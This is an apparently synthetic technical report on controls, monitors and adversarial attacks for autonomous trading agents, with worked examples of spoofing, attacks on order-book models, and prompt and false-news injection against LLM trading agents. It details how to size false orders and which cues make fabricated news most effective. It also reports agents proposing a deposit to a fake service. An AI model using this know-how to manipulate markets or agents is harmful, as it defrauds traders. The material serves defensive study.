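# Safety Limits and Live Monitoring for Autonomous Trading Agents in Adversarial Markets

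## What a trading agent does and where it can be controlled

An autonomous trading agent is software that decides on buy and sell orders in a financial market and sends them without a person approving each one. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an order. Some agents get their policy from reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. In others, called LLM agents, a large language model reads news as well as prices and writes the order. Banks and trading firms have automated trading for decades, mostly with rules that programmers wrote by hand. With a learned policy, however, nobody can tell from the code what the agent will do in a situation it has not met before.

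Safety therefore depends heavily on controls outside the agent: limits on the orders it may send, software that monitors it and its account, and a way to stop it. These controls have to work in a market where other people gain from the agent's mistakes.

### What an order costs

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Suppose the book looks like this at the moment an agent decides to sell 1,000 shares:

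| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell orders | $20.04 | 600 |
| Sell orders | $20.02 | 500 |
| Buy orders | $20.00 | 400 |
| Buy orders | $19.99 | 300 |
| Buy orders | $19.97 | 500 |

The decision price is $20.01, the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices. A market order trades at once at the prices available in the order book. Here it sells 400 shares at $20.00, 300 at $19.99 and 300 at $19.97, for $19,988 in all, or $19.988 a share. The implementation shortfall is the gap between the decision price and the average price obtained, which here is 2.2 cents a share, or $22 in all. Of that, $10 is half the gap between the best buy and sell prices, which any seller who trades at once pays. The other $12 arises because the order was larger than the 400 shares buyers wanted at the best price.

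The sale also lowers the best buy price by three cents, to $19.97. This drop is the agent's market impact. New buyers may refill the book within seconds, or they may hold back, particularly if they suspect more selling is coming.

A limit order sets the worst price the agent will accept. With a limit of $19.99, the agent sells 700 shares immediately and the other 300 wait in the order book. If the market falls to $19.90 before anyone buys them, the agent still holds 300 shares it meant to sell, and selling them now would bring in at least 11 cents a share less than the decision price. This simple safety limit therefore reduces the risk of a bad price but adds the risk of an unfinished sale.

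### How an agent chooses its orders

Now suppose the agent has to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day. A US trading day lasts six and a half hours, or 78 five-minute intervals, so an even pace would be about 1,282 shares per interval. Reinforcement learning describes the task in four terms.

- The *state* is what the agent observes at the start of an interval: shares unsold, time left, the order book, recent volume and price swings.
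- The *action* is its choice for that interval, such as "sell 2,000 shares with market orders".
- The *reward* is the score that follows. A natural choice is r = q × (p − p₀), where q is the number of shares sold in the interval, p the average price obtained and p₀ the price when the day's order began.
- The *policy* maps each state to an action.

Once the agent has sold everything, the day's rewards add up to the negative of the implementation shortfall in dollars. Training runs the policy through many simulated days and adjusts it towards actions that led to higher totals. Selling fast pushes the price down, as in the example above, while selling slowly leaves more time for the price to drift, and the agent must sell any remaining shares at the close at whatever price it can get. A trained policy sells faster when the order book shows many buyers and more slowly when it shows few. This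 responsiveness is the reason to use a trained policy, but it also lets anyone who can change how the book looks change what the agent does.

This reward ignores the agent's share of the market's volume. Training maximises the average reward, so a rare disaster counts for little if ordinary days go well. The simulator matters just as much, because if it replays recorded prices that do not react to the agent's own selling, the best-scoring policy may be to sell all 100,000 shares in whichever interval the price looks highest.

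An LLM agent has a policy too, though usually nobody has trained it on trading rewards. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) write the policy as π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price), where m is the day's market data and x is text from news, social media and company fundamentals. The last two outputs are the prices at which the agent will sell to take a gain or limit a loss. Their test agent is 130 lines of Python around a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they consider realistic for a retail trader. The policy of such an agent consists of its written instructions and the model's interpretation of the text. This makes it vulnerable to information injection, in which someone publishes false content that the agent treats as evidence.

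An agent's risks depend on its job. An *execution agent*, like the one above, receives a fixed order and controls only timing and price. It begins the day with 100,000 shares, so a position cap hardly constrains it, but a participation cap does, by limiting its share of the volume traded. A *market-making agent* posts buy and sell orders at the same time and earns the gap between them. It typically loses money when better-informed traders take its out-of-date prices and leave it with a growing position on the wrong side, so a position cap is vital. A *portfolio agent* decides what to hold and in what amounts. Its errors may take weeks to show up as too much money in one stock or a deepening drawdown, which is the percentage fall from the account's highest past value. A *news-reading agent* built on a language model can do any of these jobs, but the text it reads can also mislead it.

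### The path of one order

The 1,000-share sale passes through six points, and a limit or a monitor can act at each of them.

1. **Data comes in.** The agent receives prices, the order book, its own holdings and perhaps news. A filter can reject a price that is minutes old or absurdly far from the last one, and can restrict the agent to named news sources. A monitor can compare two independent feeds.
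2. **The policy produces an order.** Only training and instructions act here. A monitor can still record the state and the chosen action, so that a person can later reconstruct why the agent sold.
3. **The order gate checks it.** This software stands between agent and market and passes, alters or rejects each order. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry-led standards body for wholesale markets, names the usual checks: price collars (bounds on how far an order's price may stray from the market), maximum order sizes, and position or risk limits tied to profit and loss. At the firms it describes, these controls sit outside the AI and work independently of it.
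4. **The broker checks it again.** The broker tests for available cash, permitted products and permitted order types. Because another company runs these checks on its own machines, they still hold if someone takes over the agent's computer.
5. **The exchange matches it.** The order meets the book. Exchanges can also halt trading or refuse extreme prices, but they set those rules to protect the market as a whole, and an agent can lose its entire account without triggering any of them.
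6. **The account record changes.** Reports of the completed trades come back, and the agent's software updates its cash and holdings. A monitor can compare this record with the broker's and measure drawdown from it.

The last point feeds the first. If the report of the sale goes missing, the agent's record still shows 1,000 shares to sell, so the agent sells them again. Each order would pass a size check.

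Retail brokers expose this path as a set of tools that an outside agent can call. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools to simulate an order and get warnings, place the order, cancel it and look up its status. The warnings are a soft limit because they don't block anything by themselves. The hard limit is at the broker, where the agent can trade only in one dedicated account, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent can still read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

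### Discouraging, blocking and detecting

Training, gates and monitors protect in different ways, so a designer who substitutes one for another will probably leave a gap. For example, the agent with 100,000 shares to sell might have a participation cap of 10%.

Training can discourage an agent from breaching a cap by subtracting a penalty from its reward. But if the penalty is worth $500 and the policy estimates that selling faster will save $800, it will breach the cap because doing so gives a higher expected reward. A constrained Markov decision process, a formal version of the problem that keeps expected costs below a set bound, limits the average cost but still allows breaches on particular days. With either method, what the policy learns holds only to the extent that the live market resembles the training data.

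A gate blocks any order that would breach a limit, whatever the policy computes. If the cap leaves room for 1,000 more shares in the current interval, the gate rejects an order for 1,500. A shield, which is a gate that substitutes a permitted action, cuts the order to 1,000 instead. A gate checks only what someone has written a rule for, so an order to sell 800 shares because of a forged news story goes through if its size and price are normal.

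A monitor can detect patterns that no single order reveals, such as the agent selling and buying back the same stock forty times since the morning. But it works after the fact, so the agent can keep trading until the alarm is raised and the response takes effect. The most it can trade in that time is the largest permitted order times the highest permitted order rate times the delay. If the gate permits 1,000 shares per order and five orders a second, and the alarm and response together take four seconds, the agent can trade 20,000 shares before anything stops it. A slow monitor may be tolerable if the gate's limits are tight, but if they are loose, it mostly records losses that it was too slow to prevent.

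FMSB argues that efforts to explain how complex models work will meet practical limits, and that firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls. This is sensible advice for the loss of control over size and price. It helps less with the forged story, where the input is at fault and the output looks normal, so a monitor for a news-reading agent has to cover inputs as well.

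### Why past data understate the danger

A market is adversarial when others, some of them acting legally, profit from the agent's errors and adapt to its behaviour. Suppose the execution agent sells about 1,282 shares at the start of every five-minute interval. Another firm notices the pattern, sells just before each sale and buys back just after it. If this costs the agent one cent a share, the day's sale brings in $1,000 less. A test on last year's prices would not show this loss, because the agent was not trading then.

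Historical frequencies are misleading in the same way. A policy may make a bad decision in a state that occurred only once in ten thousand intervals of historical data, which looks negligible. But an adversary who finds that state and can reproduce it will do so as often as it is profitable, so the historical frequency has little bearing on the future one.

An attacker can find such a weakness with little access or effort. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has a public social-media account and no knowledge of the agent's model or instructions. Two of their short fabricated stories, written once and never tuned against the agent, changed its decision on all 15 US stocks they tested. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists both the exploitation of order flow and poisoned data as risks. Attackers also face risks, since trading ahead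 of somebody can lose money and publishing false news to move a price is market manipulation. These risks deter some attackers, but a back-test (a replay of the strategy on historical prices) does not include the rest.

### Who uses trading agents in late 2026

Professional firms are cautious, at least about the newer techniques. FMSB found that firms most often use AI as one component of a larger system, such as a forecast of price or volume that ordinary code then uses to split and send orders. FMSB understood that, in February 2026, generative AI was not used directly in trading and no market-facing AI ran with full autonomy, meaning without human supervision. Many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, and this report also counts software that sends orders under a trader's supervision as a trading agent.

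The evidence for this caution is thinner than the number of sources suggests. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. For the first point, she cites the FMSB review, which is based on discussions with FMSB's own members. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported the same view from professional traders, who cited the risk of rogue agents but also have an interest in protecting their jobs. At least one source, Euromoney's *Foreign exchange*, makes a contrary claim, crediting the Dutch bank ING with "fully autonomous trading algos" in currencies.

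Retail brokers have moved faster. Most of their links use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI applications call an outside service's tools. Robinhood (2026) opened its service on 27 May and limited each agent to the money its owner deposits in a dedicated account. The Information reported more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers. By 29 September, Robinhood (2026) counted over 150,000, with agents using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is around 200 uses per account per day, presumably mostly requests for data. The company also announced agents built into its own app. These need the customer's approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn that requirement off.

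When Interactive Brokers (2026) launched its link to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June, clients had to approve every trade. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, reported on 22 October that connected AI platforms could now submit orders without that approval. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* sets out the terms. A client must first make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving each one. The agent then works in an "AI Partition", a separate part of the account that holds only the cash the client transfers. The agent cannot borrow, sell short or trade penny stocks, and the broker slows its orders, which limits the damage it can do before anyone reacts. In the Canadian version of *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the client still submits every order.

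According to the main page, revoking the agent's access does not cancel its pending or partly filled orders, so a kill switch must cancel open orders as well as prevent new ones. Interactive Brokers also warns there that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", hands over full control of the account without limits. This seems to conflict with the partition. The warning most likely concerns agents that operate the ordinary website as if they were the client, and so are not subject to the partition's restrictions.

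Other brokers offer similar links. *Connecting your Claude account to Public in 2 minutes*, a guide from the broker Public, describes software that lets Claude place orders in stocks, options and crypto from a conversation. Webull's developer documentation includes instructions for placing orders through outside AI platforms.

Customers are largely responsible for watching these agents. Robinhood states in *Put institutional power to work* that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, and that their trading may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A bank has a trading desk and a risk department to oversee its execution algorithm, while a retail customer may have only a phone notification that arrives after the trade.

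## Find out how hostile orders can mislead the agent

An agent that predicts prices from the order book gets some of its data from people who may profit when the prediction is wrong. Anyone who can place an order can alter the book, so an adversary can mislead the agent without access to its code. In the best-known method, spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to create a false picture of supply or demand.

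### One false order

Suppose the best buy order (the bid) is at $100.00 and the best sell order (the ask) is at $100.02, each for 500 shares. One common way to turn such a book into a short-term forecast is the size-weighted price:

size-weighted price = (bid × ask size + ask × bid size) ÷ (bid size + ask size)

Each price is weighted by the number of shares on the other side, so the result moves towards the ask when the bid has more shares. The reasoning is that the smaller queue will probably run out first. With 500 shares on each side, the result is $100.010, the midpoint.

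Now an adversary adds a bid for 1,500 shares at $100.00, with no intention of buying them. The bid size becomes 2,000, and the formula gives (100.00 × 500 + 100.02 × 2,000) ÷ 2,500 = $100.016, although nobody has traded. If the agent buys whenever the size-weighted price reaches $100.015, it buys the 500 shares on offer at $100.02 each. If those shares belong to the adversary, who then cancels the false bid, the adversary earns $10 more than by selling them immediately at $100.00.

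The designer can calculate how large a false order must be to trigger the agent. Let I be the imbalance, (bid size − ask size) ÷ (bid size + ask size). The size-weighted price equals the midpoint plus I times half the gap between bid and ask. To reach a given I, the adversary must raise the bid size to ask size × (1 + I) ÷ (1 − I). A trigger at $100.015 corresponds to I = 0.5, which requires a bid size of 1,500 and therefore 1,000 false shares. A trigger at $100.019 corresponds to I = 0.9 and requires 9,000 false shares. The adversary needs nine times as many false shares to reach the higher trigger, but the agent would also miss most genuine signals.

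### Attacks on price predictors

A learned model has no visible trigger, so an adversary has to search for the orders that mislead it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) searched for such orders using Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For each stock they trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (a plain layered neural network) and an LSTM (a neural network built for sequences). Each model used one minute of order-book averages to predict whether the average would be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later.

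Their average covers the ten best prices on each side and weights each price by its own size. In the example above, the same 1,500 false shares would *lower* this average to $100.004. An adversary who knows that an agent uses "a size-weighted price" but guesses the wrong formula may push that price the wrong way.

The attack searched for the order sizes that would most increase a model's error, with at most $100,000 of orders in total. It cut the Ford perceptron's accuracy from 37% to 7%, and successful attacks needed about $24,000 of orders on average, or 0.4% of the shares in the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered its accuracy by only three percentage points. The General Electric models were about as fragile. The Nvidia models were much more robust, and their perceptron's accuracy fell from 36% to 28%. Nvidia traded at about $180 a share, against $9 for Ford, and had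 a fifth of the trading volume, so the attack could not adjust whole-share orders finely enough.

This attacker knew the model's parameters and the whole minute of market data in advance, which Goldblum and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tested a weaker attacker, who prepares one fixed sequence of orders on a stand-in model and replays it against a different model on new data. Their results show that keeping the model secret is a weak defence. For Ford, a sequence computed on the perceptron turned 40% of the LSTM's eligible correct predictions into the wrong answer the attacker wanted, and even one computed on the simple linear model turned 31%.

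However, the LSTM was right only 36% of the time to begin with, when guessing would give 33%, so the 40% amounts to at most about 15% of all its predictions going from right to wrong. The attacked models made no trades, and nobody measured financial losses. The market data were recorded, so other traders could not respond to the false orders.

### Attacks on trading policies

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) comes closer to showing a real loss. The study used ABIDES, a simulator in which programmed traders respond to one another's orders, to test attacks on three agents trained by reinforcement learning: a simple baseline, an ensemble that picks among three algorithms, and an agent from an industrial partner. The attacker was another learning agent with the same starting budget as its victim. Each pairing ran for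 50 simulated days in each of three market configurations.

| Victim | Cut in victim's returns | Attacker's loss, as share of its budget | Share of victim's loss from direct trades with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83–95% | 14–20% | 12–18% |
| Ensemble | 74–75% | 21–29% | 14–15% |
| Industrial | 64–71% | 38–43% | 10–14% |

The last column suggests that the attacker did most of its damage by changing the book and leading the victim into bad trades with others. In one configuration, the industrial agent's mean reward fell from 0.92 to −1.09 even though its output probabilities moved by only 16% on average.

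"Gray-box" means that the attacker receives the victim's decision at every step but does not know its code, network or training method. The attacker's reward in training depends on how far its orders shift the victim's output probabilities. Ataiefard and Hemmati argue that trading decisions are public on many platforms. However, platforms do not publish the probabilities, and on an anonymous exchange an outsider would have to infer even the decisions.

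They also conclude that the attacker loses less than the victim. This is doubtful because the two percentages appear to have different bases. The victim's loss is a share of the profit it would otherwise have made (in the worst case it exceeds 100%), while the attacker's loss is a share of its whole budget. Suppose both start with $100,000 and the victim would have earned $5,000. An 80% cut in profit costs the victim $4,000, but a 20% loss of budget costs the attacker $20,000. On those figures, the attack makes sense only as sabotage or for someone with another position that gains from it.

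Ataiefard and Hemmati compare the attack with a market that has no attacker, so their results cannot separate the damage done by crafted orders from the damage any extra trader would do. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, used random orders as a control in a toy market where a market maker adjusts its prices to the imbalance in the book. Crafted orders cut the market maker's mean profit to 67% of normal, and random orders of the same kind cut it to 71%. The advantage of crafted orders was much larger in the Nasdaq experiment, where the attacker worked directly on the victim's inputs. In the toy market, too, the attacker lost money on average.

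These early results come from attacks on simple agents. They make it likely that an agent that reads the order book is easy to disturb, but they don't show that anyone can profit from disturbing it.

### What stands in the attacker's way

A false order can trade until its owner cancels it. In the example, the false bid is in the queue behind 500 shares. If somebody sells 2,000 shares, the adversary has to buy 1,500 of them for $150,000. If the price then drops three cents, the adversary loses $45, compared with a gain of $10 when the attack works. On these figures, the attack loses money on average once the chance of this loss exceeds 10 in 55, or about 18%. The formal condition for a spoofable book in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) also accounts for the possibility that the false order trades.

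A spoofer can reduce this risk by placing the order further from the best price, but it has less influence there. Fabre and Challet (2025) studied this trade-off on the crypto exchange Coinbase in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a network to predict the price one second after an order arrives, using the order's size and distance from the best price among its inputs. For each of 88 million orders from December 2024, they then calculated whether placing that order as a false one would, on average, have benefited a trader with a small genuine order on the opposite side. This was true of 31% of the large orders (at least $4,500).

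That is not an estimate of how common spoofing is, because the data don't show who placed an order or why, and market makers have ordinary reasons to post at several prices. Almost none of these suspicious orders stood at the best price, so the example above is the simplest form of the attack but probably not the usual one. An agent that reads ten price levels gives a spoofer safer places to put false orders than one that reads only the best bid and ask.

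A given trading policy is likely to be more exposed to spoofing in a thinly traded stock than in a busy one. Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, simulated a spoofer who posts a false bid for 200 units in a market where most others trade one unit at a time. When a market maker kept many orders close to the asset's underlying value, the bid had little effect on the price, partly because the market maker's sell orders undercut the spoofer's. In thin markets, the two more effective spoofing strategies clearly hurt traders who learned from the order book, while traders who ignored it gained because they could sell at the inflated prices. Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, also found that simulated traders who used order-book imbalance lost to a spoofer, and that the harm grew with the size of the false order up to a limit.

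*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) points out that back-tests miss these reactions because recorded order books cannot show them.

The attacker also has to finish before the order book changes. In the simulations by Gu and colleagues, spoofers who could update their orders about every 50 time steps earned 13% to 35% more than those who had to wait about 167, and fewer of their false orders traded. Noise also makes profitable manipulation harder to find. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, had a learning agent search for it in a simulated market. The agent succeeded at moderate volatility, but at high volatility neither it nor the conventional method found any.

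Spoofing is a crime in the United States, where the Dodd-Frank Act defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel" before execution (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020). Cartea (2020) reports that, in a model of a spoofer who weighs extra revenue against the expected fine, spoofing declines as the expected fine rises. But the expected fine depends on the chance of getting caught, and intent is hard to prove. Gu and colleagues describe the trader Navinder Sarao, who changed or cancelled his orders 19,000 times and made $40 million. Designers should rely very little on the law to deter spoofing on crypto exchanges, where Fabre and Challet see no real surveillance or strong regulation.

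### List the inputs an adversary can move

The list should come from the code that builds the agent's state, because design documents tend to leave things out.

1. Write down every number the policy receives, and trace each one back to raw data. A momentum indicator, for instance, is only a function of past prices, so whoever can move those prices can move the indicator.
2. For each raw input, name who can move it and with what kind of order.
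3. Find the smallest change that alters the agent's action. Replay recorded states, add a false order of increasing size at each price level, and note when the action changes. Then work out the capital this would take and the loss if the order trades.
4. Compare how long the change lasts with how the agent samples the input. If the agent takes a single snapshot at a predictable moment, a false order needs to stand for only a few milliseconds. If it uses a ten-second average, an order that stands for 0.2 seconds has 2% of its full effect.
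5. Name another input that would reveal the change and that the same order does not move. A ten-level imbalance is no check on the size-weighted price, since one false bid shifts both.

For an agent that trades a single stock, part of the result might look like this:

| Input | Who can move it | Cost | Duration | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted price at best bid and ask | Anyone who can place orders | Capital for the order, and a loss if it trades | Until it trades or its owner cancels | Completed trades |
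| Shares waiting at deeper prices | Anyone who can place orders | Capital, with less risk of a trade | Often longer, as few trades reach these prices | Usual lifetime of orders at those prices |
| Last traded price | Anyone who can trade one share | Half the bid–ask gap, plus fees | Until the next trade | Midpoint on another exchange |
| Five-minute volume | Two accounts that trade with each other | Fees on both sides | Up to five minutes | Volume on other exchanges |
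| Price of a related asset | Anyone active in that market | Depends on that market's book | As long as the other price stays distorted | Trades in the agent's own stock |

Fabre and Challet found that large Bitcoin orders shifted their model's forecast for ether, another cryptocurrency, while ether orders had only a weak and irregular effect on its Bitcoin forecast. An adversary could therefore mislead an agent that trades ether by placing large Bitcoin orders, which the agent's owner could miss by monitoring only the ether market.

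If an input is easy to manipulate and has no independent check, the simplest remedy is to remove it. This may hurt the agent's performance less than expected. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) made simulated traders ignore one price level at a time. The traders relied most on the best bid and ask, and did about as well when they ignored any one of the deeper levels. The suspicious Coinbase orders were also at those deeper levels. If an agent ignores them, a spoofer can mislead it only with orders at the best price, where false orders are most likely to trade.

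Adversarial training, in which the agent practises against a hostile opponent, exposes the agent to false orders only if the opponent can place them. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026), for example, the opponent sets market-wide parameters such as price drift and liquidity instead of placing false orders.

### Why an order gate may not help

Suppose the gate allows at most 1,000 shares per order, prices within 1% of the midpoint and a position of up to 5,000 shares. A false bid leads the agent to buy 500 shares at $100.02. A minute later, a false sell order leads it to sell them at $100.00. The agent has lost $10 and holds no shares, and both of its own orders were well within every limit. If this happens 200 times in a day, the agent loses $2,000, yet its position never exceeds 500 shares.

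On a $1 million account, a 5% drawdown limit would be reached only after 25 such days, or later if the agent's other trades make money. A much tighter limit that forces the agent to sell all its holdings would give adversaries something new to trigger. A monitor that tracks the average result per round trip would show the pattern sooner.

The gate can also read the same corrupted data as the agent. Suppose the agent's participation is capped at 10% of volume. If 20,000 shares trade in an interval, the agent may trade 2,000. If two cooperating accounts pass another 10,000 shares between them, the cap rises to 3,000 just when the volume data is least reliable. A price collar has the same weakness if its reference is the midpoint of an order book that the adversary can manipulate. The inventory should therefore include the gate's inputs as well as the agent's, and the gate should take its reference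 price and volume from a different source wherever one exists.

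## Find out how false news and tampered records can mislead the agent

Anyone who can publish text can try to steer an LLM agent. Suppose the agent holds 100 shares of a company and checks the news every few minutes. An adversary has three ways to try to make it trade badly.

- **Hidden instructions.** The adversary plants a command in a web page, a post or a tool's reply, hoping that the model will follow it. This is prompt injection.
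- **False evidence.** The adversary publishes an invented report that police have arrested the company's chief executive. The report contains no command. The agent sells because its owner told it to act on bad news. This is information injection.
- **Altered records.** The adversary changes the file that lists the agent's holdings so that it shows no shares. The agent then buys 100 shares it already has.

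A filter that looks for commands finds nothing in the invented report, and a perfect check on the news would miss the altered file.

### Hidden instructions

When Wang and Saxena planted instructions in the input of their GPT-4o-mini agent, 14% of its decisions changed. Text that claimed authority over the agent changed the most, at 23%. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have, and excluding it raises the average to 16%. Wang and Saxena attribute the low rate to the fixed objective in the agent's own instructions. The agent's simplicity probably also helped, since it can only return an order.

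Agents with tools can be attacked in more ways. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic trading systems, cites success rates of 11% to 30% for hidden instructions against GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those figures come from general-purpose agents. The review also found two trading systems whose released code runs model-written programs directly on the owner's computer, where a hidden instruction could do much more than place a bad order.

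*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku operated a crypto wallet. Six of the ten tasks contained a trap, and the models avoided most of the traps. However, both models proposed a deposit to a fake service they had found in the documentation. A list of approved addresses blocked it. In a scripted version of the same attack, two language-model checkers approved the deposit. The test is small, but it favours fixed lists over checks by a second model. For a stock-trading agent, the equivalent is a list of permitted stocks and no permission to move money out of the account.

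### False news

For the main experiment, Wang and Saxena gave the agent prices, technical indicators and news for each of 15 US stocks. They recorded its baseline decision: whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. Then they added one fabricated item and ran the agent ten more times. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the quantity differed from the baseline. As a control, they ran the clean input ten times per stock, and none of those 150 decisions changed.

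Fabricated information changed 62% of decisions in 3,750 runs, while instructions changed 14% in 3,000 runs. Follow-up experiments bring the total to about 10,000 decisions.

| What the adversary fabricated | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete event | 79% |
| A panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of indicators | 53% |
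| A vague shift in sentiment | 51% |

Counting any change as a success is a loose standard, but it matters little because 95% of the successful attacks changed the action itself, for example from hold to sell. In a separate set of runs built around realistic events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted.

The headline comparison does not cleanly separate evidence from instructions, because the one-sided selections also told the agent to decide on those indicators alone. But without those selections, the average for fabricated information rises slightly, to 64%. The experiment also lacks a control with harmless added text, so some decisions may have changed only because the input was longer.

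An attack can also change the agent's decisions without causing a loss. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. Each fabricated item led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000, but a single item had little effect on the final balance. A sustained campaign of good news left the account with $1,309 more on average than the baseline, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but increased its maximum drawdown by 7.9 percentage points. A campaign of bad news cost $309 on average. The replayed prices did not react to the agent's orders, and no attacker traded against it. The adversary controlled the direction of the agent's trades, but whether they made money depended on how prices moved. A monitor that checks only for losses could therefore miss a successful attack for weeks.

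### What makes a fake effective

Credibility cues seem to strongly affect whether false news misleads the agent. The invented arrest changed the decision every time it named an official source and carried a marker of urgency, but never when the same claim had neither cue. Labeling the report as unconfirmed cut the success of the strongest stories by 60% to 80%. However, each variant ran only five times on a single stock, and the review of academic systems provides contrary evidence. In that review, newer models sold after a report of an official investigation that named no source. A designer should not assume that an agent will ignore unsourced claims.

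The amount of other news made no difference. On three stocks, Wang and Saxena mixed the fake headline with as many as 240 others, and it succeeded every time. The other headlines were general market commentary, so the test does not show what would happen if a genuine report contradicted the fake. The agent usually distinguished between companies, and a story written for one changed decisions about another only 7% of the time.

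An attack's success also depends on what the agent would have done without it. A fake indicator panel succeeded 91% of the time when the agent would have held, and 12% when it would have bought. In the second case, the real indicators in the agent's input already supported buying. A false report of a concrete event succeeded 69% and 100% of the time, respectively. The agent's original decision was to hold for ten stocks and to buy for five others, so other differences between the companies may contribute to these results.

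When the agent already owned the stock, no attack changed its decision. This isn't evidence of robustness, because the agent sold in that state even without an attack, and an attack that also led to a sale counted as no change. Anyone repeating the test should include an agent that owns shares and plans to keep them.

A more cautious trading mode protected the agent unevenly. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28%, almost entirely by reducing it to zero on the three stocks the agent was going to hold. On the two it was going to buy, the average fell only from 75% to 70%.

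### Larger and newer models

The larger of two models tested was better at rejecting false information that it could check against its other input. Wang and Saxena replayed five attacks, including their two strongest, on five stocks. The average success rate fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o never fell for the fake indicator panel or the invented agreement between sources, both of which contradicted data in its input. Attacks that used invented events still succeeded 93% of the time, because nothing in the input contradicted them.

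GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better overall, at 45%. The invented events never changed its decision on the two stocks it had planned to hold, but changed it in 33% to 100% of cases on the other three. The fake indicator panel, which never misled GPT-4o, misled GPT-5 in 60% of cases.

A test that labels fabricated items as adversarial can make a model look safer than it is. The main experiment used such labels. On a set of strong attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every labelled item, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. Three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, changed 60% to 72% of their decisions under the same conditions. Real attacks carry no label, so only the unlabelled figure applies to a deployed agent.

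In the review's results for newer models, each model held 300 shares and read one unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case, nearly always the entire position.

Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In the best known, on 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cost its shareholders $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The other two hoaxes were a fake post in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon.

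| Share of decisions to sell | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press hijack, 2013 | 4% at most | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly post, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon report, 2023 | 4% at most | 99% | 90% |

Luna usually held after the reports of explosions, citing the need for confirmation, but it sold every time in response to the press release. Its caution depends on the form of the news.

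An agent can appear cautious only because its model has memorized a famous hoax. The Associated Press replay replaced the president's name with his title. When the original name was kept, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Famous hoaxes are therefore poor tests, and testers should write new ones.

These three models are fast and cheap, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the reviewed systems, now defaults to GPT-6 Sol, which neither study tested.

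### Several agents instead of one

Some systems divide the decision among several copies of a model, each with a different role. Wang and Saxena compared three arrangements on eight stocks, with one attack of each type.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Debate: three analysts exchange views twice, then a trader decides | 74% |
| Chain: news analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
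| Hierarchical aggregation: three separate analysts, then an aggregator, then a trader | 9% |

Debate failed because the analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a consensus. The rate was even higher, at 84%, when measured against the debating group's own baseline. In the hierarchical arrangement, the aggregator compared the story with assessments based on price and company data, and the trader received a hedged summary. The false story still appeared in an analyst's output in every run, but the trader usually did not act on it.

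The hierarchical arrangement is the best measured defence against false news. On clean input, it traded as often as the single agent, though each traded on only one stock in eight. The comparison does not show how often it acts on *genuine* breaking news. A system that ignored every dramatic report would score just as well but would be useless for trading on news.

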